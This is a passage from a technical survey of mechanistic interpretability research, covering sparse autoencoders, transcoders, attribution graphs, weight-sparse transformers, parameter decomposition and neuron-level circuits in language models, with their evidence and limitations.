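The number of features chosen affects which ones appear. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, three did: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and think a smaller set may be a useful summary of a larger one. The third base64 feature was a discovery, since nobody had expected the model to make that distinction.

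But splitting makes it hard to say which set of features is the right one. Paulo and Belrose found that even when the autoencoder's size is fixed, its features depend heavily on the random seed. Any circuit built from such features therefore partly reflects how researchers trained the autoencoder.

It was also unclear whether the method would work on large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time. The team trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model, and found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. This showed that the method worked on large models, but features from a single layer don't form a circuit.

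### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) connected features across layers. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then searched for circuits using the gradient-based estimates that others had applied to attention heads.

An autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, so the researchers gave the remainder its own node. If $\epsilon$ is the difference between the real activation and the reconstruction, then

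$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

holds exactly. The features in $\hat{x}$ have possible interpretations and the error node $\epsilon$ has none. In their autoencoders, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, using pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, while reproducing half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison favours the features, because an error node contains a whole vector, whereas a neuron contains one number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

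One circuit shows how the model chooses a verb after "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb form directly. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. To keep the circuit small enough to label, the researchers limited it to 86 nodes, and it reproduced only about a fifth of the model's behaviour (a faithfulness of 0.21).

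They also used the features to repair a classifier. Its training data contained biographies of professors and nurses in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it had learned to rely on gender. A person looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% overall and from 24.4% to 76.0% on the worst-classified group. Removing neurons instead gave an overall accuracy of 75.5%.

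Other practical tests were less encouraging. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts in a model and steering its output. Prompting steered models better than autoencoder features did, and the difference between average activations with and without a concept detected concepts better. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that on unfamiliar kinds of data, classifiers using autoencoder features recognized harmful requests less reliably than simple linear classifiers did. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

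In both tests, researchers already knew what concept they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. In the classifier experiment, by contrast, they used the features to find an unwanted signal without any examples that separated gender from profession. Learned features may therefore be more useful for finding unexpected parts of a computation than for detecting known concepts. The poor detection results still matter for circuits, because if a feature misses many instances of its supposed concept, the label on that node is unreliable.

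### Reading weights through an MLP layer

The connections between autoencoder features through an MLP layer depend on the input. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's total. If the neuron's other inputs add up to 1, its output rises from 1 to 3. If they add up to −5, its output is 0 with or without the feature. A feature after the layer typically depends on many neurons like this. Researchers can measure the connection between two features on one text, but they can't find a single weight that applies to every text.

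Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, solved this by replacing the layer's computation. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, but a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input and tries to produce the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Its training minimizes

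$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1,$$

where the second term is the sum of the feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the residual stream. At a given token, feature $i$ in an earlier layer contributes

$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big)$$

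to the total of feature $j$ in a later layer. The first factor depends on the text, but the second is the same for every text. For example, if the second factor is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the later feature's total. The second factor is a virtual weight like those in the 2021 framework, with learned features in place of neurons.

A feature can also affect features at other positions through a head's OV matrix, and researchers multiply that contribution by the attention weight. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that, for a given input, OV circuits and transcoders form a strictly linear graph. Researchers can therefore trace effects through it without approximating any nonlinear function.

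Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret some features without looking at texts that activate them. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows how strongly each token directly activates the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind comparison on a larger model, the researchers found 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Transcoders therefore gave the researchers fixed weights without making the features harder to understand.

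### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to whole models in *Circuit Tracing*. They studied an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of their attribution graphs shows how features contribute to each other and to a chosen output token for one prompt.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each one reads the residual stream at a single layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

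$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The sparsity penalty uses tanh, which levels off as an activation grows, so it shrinks strong activations less than the simple autoencoder's penalty does.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs because each feature can write to several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that path with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the same signal step by step, the graph doesn't show that process.

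The researchers build and test a graph in six steps:

1. They replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder, which gives a "replacement model".
2. For one prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values from the original model. They also add error nodes that make up the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction.
3. They calculate the strength of every connection between active nodes.
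4. They prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. They change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With the error nodes, the replacement model's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference.

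A better test is to run the replacement model without these corrections. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. They don't give this figure for Haiku.

In step 3, the connection from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the strength

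$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths through residual connections and attention heads. The total of each feature, before its threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming connections.

The frozen attention patterns and the sum over paths come from the 2021 framework, where the paths stopped at MLP neurons. In an attribution graph, the transcoder's features replace those neurons, and the paths can continue from one feature to the next.

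A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers convert the connections into each node to positive shares that add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along every path to the output. If a feature supplies 50% of the output's input and an error node supplies 30% of that feature's input, the error node has an influence of 15% along this path. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the influence along paths of all lengths is

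$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Haiku using attribution graphs and a transcoder with 30 million features. In their introductory example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

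The researchers looked at texts that activate each feature in the graph and grouped the features by meaning. The resulting graph has two main routes that meet at the answer:

- Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which activate features that promote saying "Austin".
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying the name of a capital, which also activate the "say Austin" features.

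The "Texas" and "say a capital" features also raise the logit for "Austin" directly. The model combines the two-step route with a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Researchers can test the graph by inhibiting features in the original model. If the graph is right, inhibiting the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but not the "say a capital" features. It did, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

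The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and found features for "California" where the first graph had features for "Texas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this result. Similar swaps worked with some places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate those features more strongly.

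Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Inhibition in these experiments means setting a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, which never happens when the model runs normally. The method also holds features in earlier layers fixed, so some of the changes there agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before running the tests, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

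The labels leave out a lot of detail. One of the "Texas" features responds to texts about law and government in Texas, and only its connection to the state matters for this prompt. The full graph also contains a feature that lowers the logit for "Austin" when that word is likely to come next. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know exactly what the features do.

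### Sums and rhymes

Researchers can check addition features more thoroughly, because they can test them on every problem of a certain size. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, they found separate routes for the final digit and the approximate size of the answer. One route combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5. Others estimate that the answer is around 92, and combining the routes gives 95.

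The route for the final digit needs an intermediate step. Before its threshold applies, a feature's total is the sum of one contribution from each number. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same value as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which equal 4 and 6, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first uses features for particular pairs of digits, and other features then combine these into the answer.

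When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as expected if it used the 9 twice and kept the correct tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The model does use both routes, but the explanation doesn't predict every answer.

Testing all the sums also revealed mistakes in the labels. The researchers had looked at ordinary texts and labeled the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as a feature for answers ending in 5. They have no complete set of inputs for concepts such as "harmful request", so similar mistakes there would be much harder to notice.

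Other graphs revealed steps that don't appear in the output. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Inhibiting the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The same intervention had no effect at other tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

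### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are all successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is a personal judgement, because researchers have no agreed standard for a satisfying explanation.

More systematic tests had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features matter to each other. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers,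 so long chains of features are less reliable than short ones.

Reconstruction errors are a common cause of failure. The largest transcoder for Haiku had an average normalized error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell how the model had recognized the request.

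The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To find them, the researchers had to compare prompts about a real person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to search millions of inactive features for the one that matters.

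Feature splitting is a problem here too. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features were even more specific in larger transcoders, so reducing the reconstruction error can make it harder to find a feature for a general concept. Grouping features by hand helps, but it takes a lot of work and depends on the researcher's judgement.

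### Explaining where heads attend

Attribution graphs use the model's attention patterns without explaining them. This is a serious gap when the attention pattern is the main part of the computation. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that name. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a step back from the 2021 account of induction heads.

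Kamath and colleagues filled in this part by returning to the QK circuit. If the residual streams at the two positions are sums of learned features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_q^T W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\,\big(d_i^T W_{QK}\,d_j\big) + \dots$$

The remaining terms contain biases and reconstruction errors. Elhage and colleagues had expanded the score in the same way, but used the token embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads instead of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, to identify which attention scores needed explaining.

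In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by attending from first names to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This circuit has the same two stages as the induction mechanism in a two-layer model, but it matches categories as well as exact tokens. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads take over when a few stop working.

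The method also led to an unexpected finding about how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. Haiku doesn't seem to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. When the researchers replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads respond differently to correct and incorrect sums.

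This way of explaining attention has limitations. Because Kamath and colleagues used autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also explains each attention score separately, although softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others. Researchers still have to work out by hand why a head didn't attend to another word.

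A head may also do something else in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying heads across a wide range of text, similar to the displays researchers already used for features. Researchers could use it to check whether a role found on one prompt is typical of a head.

### From one prompt to many

Circuits research originally aimed to interpret connections that hold for every input. A transcoder has such connections, because the virtual weights between its features don't depend on the prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had strong weights to many unrelated features, and these weights seem to be interference.

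One remedy is to give more weight to features that are active together:

$$V_{ij}' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. This removed many of the unrelated connections to the games feature. But a feature that always switches another off is never active with it, so the formula also removes some of the most important inhibitory connections.

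The researchers had more success when they limited the analysis to features active on addition problems. Most of the remaining weights made sense and connected features in the same way as the graph for 36 + 59, so the graph showed a more general procedure. It's not clear how to choose such a limited set of inputs for less structured tasks.

Other groups can now test these methods on their own models. Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models in May 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, then replicated and extended the work. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

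Published transcoders also let researchers study many features at once. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (Deng and Jin, 2026) used transcoders with 16,384 features per layer to study two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. Deng and Jin linked features in the same layer that were active together across a million tokens, then tested whether the networks had the hubs and communities found in brain networks. Such a network covers far more than one prompt, but its links are correlations. Two features can be active together because they respond to the same text, even if neither affects the other.

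## Circuits read from neurons and weights

Circuits made of learned features are subject to the errors of the second network that supplies those features. Since 2025, several groups have returned to the aim of "Zoom In" and tried to read a network's own neurons and weights. Some train or rewrite the weights so that people can read them. Others, like Cammarata, think the field gave up on ordinary neurons too early.

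### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

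The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote mark. They treated each model as a set of nodes, where a node is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. To find the circuit for a task, they trained an on-off switch for every node, aiming for accurate answers with as few nodes as possible. Nodes that are switched off stay fixed at their average value over the training data.

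At the same accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from an ordinary ("dense") model with a similar overall loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quote mark. Another is positive for a double quote mark and negative for a single one.
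2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and the sign of that value determines which closing mark gets the higher logit.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which decides whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. Its components have 283 connections, and other components they left out of their description have another 1,217.

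The bracket circuit led to successful predictions. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same list is 40 tokens long, the average is only 0.05, so the circuit predicts that the model will wrongly close only one. The full model did fail this way on long nested lists. Unmatched brackets in an earlier code comment caused the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the explanation of a sparse model revealed a weakness in models that nobody had analyzed in this way.

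The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce leading models. They hope to reach roughly the level of GPT-3. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes still have several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

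According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Drori replicated the sparse training and found that the resulting small circuits can be unfaithful to the model's computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the mean ablation they used is not a complete test of faithfulness.

To learn about existing models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect. These tests show that some signals carry over, but not that the two models compute them in the same way.

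*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether a single weight can be explained on its own. This was possible for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The paper also counts every zero weight as trivially interpretable. In a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, that alone would make almost all weights interpretable, so only the result for nonzero weights is informative.

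### Splitting the weights of a trained model

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. If $v_c = (1, 0)$ and $u_c = (0, 2)$, the part reads the first coordinate of its input and writes twice that value to the second coordinate of its output, so it turns (3, 5) into (0, 6). A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

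There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. The method looks for one in which the model needs only a few parts for any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, which took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method more reliable and reduced the compute it needs, but still used small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later applied the method to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

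In this version, a second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each part at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then run the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same for any allowed combination of strengths. Training tests this with random strengths and with strengths found by searching for the most damaging combination.

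This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both count as important under the stricter test.

The same rule discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one mechanism with ten specialized copies and marked only one as important at a time, the test could switch the other nine back on and make the output far too large. When the researchers made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

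The main decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which 205 mattered at a typical token. In the second layer, one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query parts had little effect. The layer has a typical previous-token head, but the computation behind it is spread over several heads. Describing induction with a single previous-token head may therefore leave out part of the mechanism.

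The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model, as the loss shows. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
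| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the important parts, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. A deliberate search can also find damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but these results mean that some parts labeled "unimportant" are unimportant only in combinations close to those tested in training.

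The decomposition had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, although the decomposition was more robust to differences between training and testing.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

A simpler possibility is that neurons looked bad in earlier comparisons because researchers measured them in the wrong place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on circuits compared learned features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of (0.5, −1, 1.5) writes (1, −2, 3) to the residual stream, so a circuit needs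 three output coordinates to represent what one neuron did.

Researchers at Transluce and Stanford, who first released their results in November 2025, used the activations themselves. This made circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. Changing how they estimated each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

The change concerns functions such as SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = -1.28$ the factor is about 0.22, so the output is −0.28. The curve is flat at this point, so estimating the input's effect from the slope gives −1.28 × 0 = 0. The new method, RelP, holds the factor fixed at 0.22 and gets −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the correct output. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, the method used before.

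With about 200 neurons active and the rest held at their average values, the model chose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as before. The connections are less compact, since reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 of them, far too many for anyone to read.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other state capitals. Changing any group except "state" altered the answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the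 capital to the state.

The agreement between two models and two methods suggests that the intermediate step is not an artifact of the transcoder. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and the diagram omits the other 234 neurons. They list the number of neurons as the first limitation of their method and want better ways to group and describe neurons.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

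Tigges and colleagues examined all of a model's predictions rather than its performance on one task. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 4,096 neurons from its selected experts in each layer at each token. Keeping the 320 most strongly activated neurons and setting the others to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

They then grouped the times a neuron fires by the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second use for tornadoes. Some neurons remained genuinely polysemantic.

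AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and tests measured how useful the descriptions were. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test is fairly easy, because the comparison passages were random and would rarely be close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the judge predicted strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

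The sparsity figure came from one model and left out its shared expert, a block of neurons that is active on every token. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In every family of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed at each token still rose about twentyfold:

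| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with a 200-neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement, because that circuit only has to explain why the model prefers "are" to "is". The average values of the other neurons provide the rest of what the prediction needs. The larger figures count all the neurons that help predict the next token of ordinary text. A researcher with a well-chosen question can therefore work with a few hundred neurons, even though a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

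The replication also weakens the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With the shared expert included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that chooses which experts process each token. A neuron that receives only similar tokens will look selective whatever it computes. inneratom-ai has not yet tested for this effect in the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

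These figures are also all averages over ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one of the original reasons for reverse engineering language models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Weak activations that hardly affect the average loss could still matter on rare inputs, and these measurements would not detect that.

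Shone and Dunlap found that, for facts, the number of neurons matters more than how clear their meanings are. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and in most of those layers the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. This would make it easier to compare neurons from different parts of a model.

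### Weights that the model doesn't need

A circuit for one prompt can leave out every connection from a neuron or feature that is inactive on that prompt. A description that holds for all inputs has to consider every connection, because any of them might matter on some text. This includes interference weights, the virtual weights that link unrelated units only because both use the narrow residual stream.

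*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, identifies an interference weight in a trained transformer. On the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the logit for "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight worsens any prediction it affects.

The researchers gave virtual weights two scores. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

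$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each logit, $p$ is the model's probability for each token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of one token and nothing to the others. If that token has a probability of 50%, the score is ½ × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If its probability is 0.01%, the score is about 0.0002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it raises the logit of a token that other paths have already made very unlikely.

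A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the researchers remove that weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct measure of whether a weight is interference, but it takes so much data that they calculated it only for selected weights and random samples.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness put "T" and "E" at the top, both sensible continuations in upper-case text. The largest weights can also be helpful, as in a feature for Chinese text, where they pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. But in a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved these down but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

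A feature's largest weights can be misleading. For one feature that activates on line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two roughly cancel. A reader who looked only at those weights could wrongly conclude that the feature responds to certain positions. The most effective weights were negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention provides the information that the text is code, and these negative weights keep the feature from activating on whitespace other than line breaks.

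The great majority of the most effective weights across the model were helpful. In every group of weights, the most effective helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

This made it easy to remove many useless weights. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But there were about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% is about 50 million, or 17 times as many weights as the original model has. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as in the original model, the model's predictions became much worse.

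A better score probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% lowered the loss on average, and tens of percent did so even when the researchers counted only clear cases. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that preserving 99% would take 13.6% of them. Finding those weights would require measuring how much each one helps, which took too much compute even for a one-layer model.

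The researchers think the problem is the choice of units. For example, if each of 1,000 French tokens raises the logits of the same 1,000 French tokens, describing this token by token takes a million weights, while describing it through a single "French" unit takes 2,000. They suspect some other choice of units would make the model sparse, but they don't have one yet. Parameter decomposition offers different units, but they expect interference weights between those too.

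## The dispute over full reverse engineering

Elhage and colleagues gave a safety reason for reverse engineering transformers. If researchers could turn a language model's weights into something like readable source code, they might explain the safety problems of existing models more systematically, identify problems nobody had noticed, and perhaps anticipate those of future powerful models. A correct account of the weights would apply to every input, including those that behavioural tests miss because testers didn't think of them.

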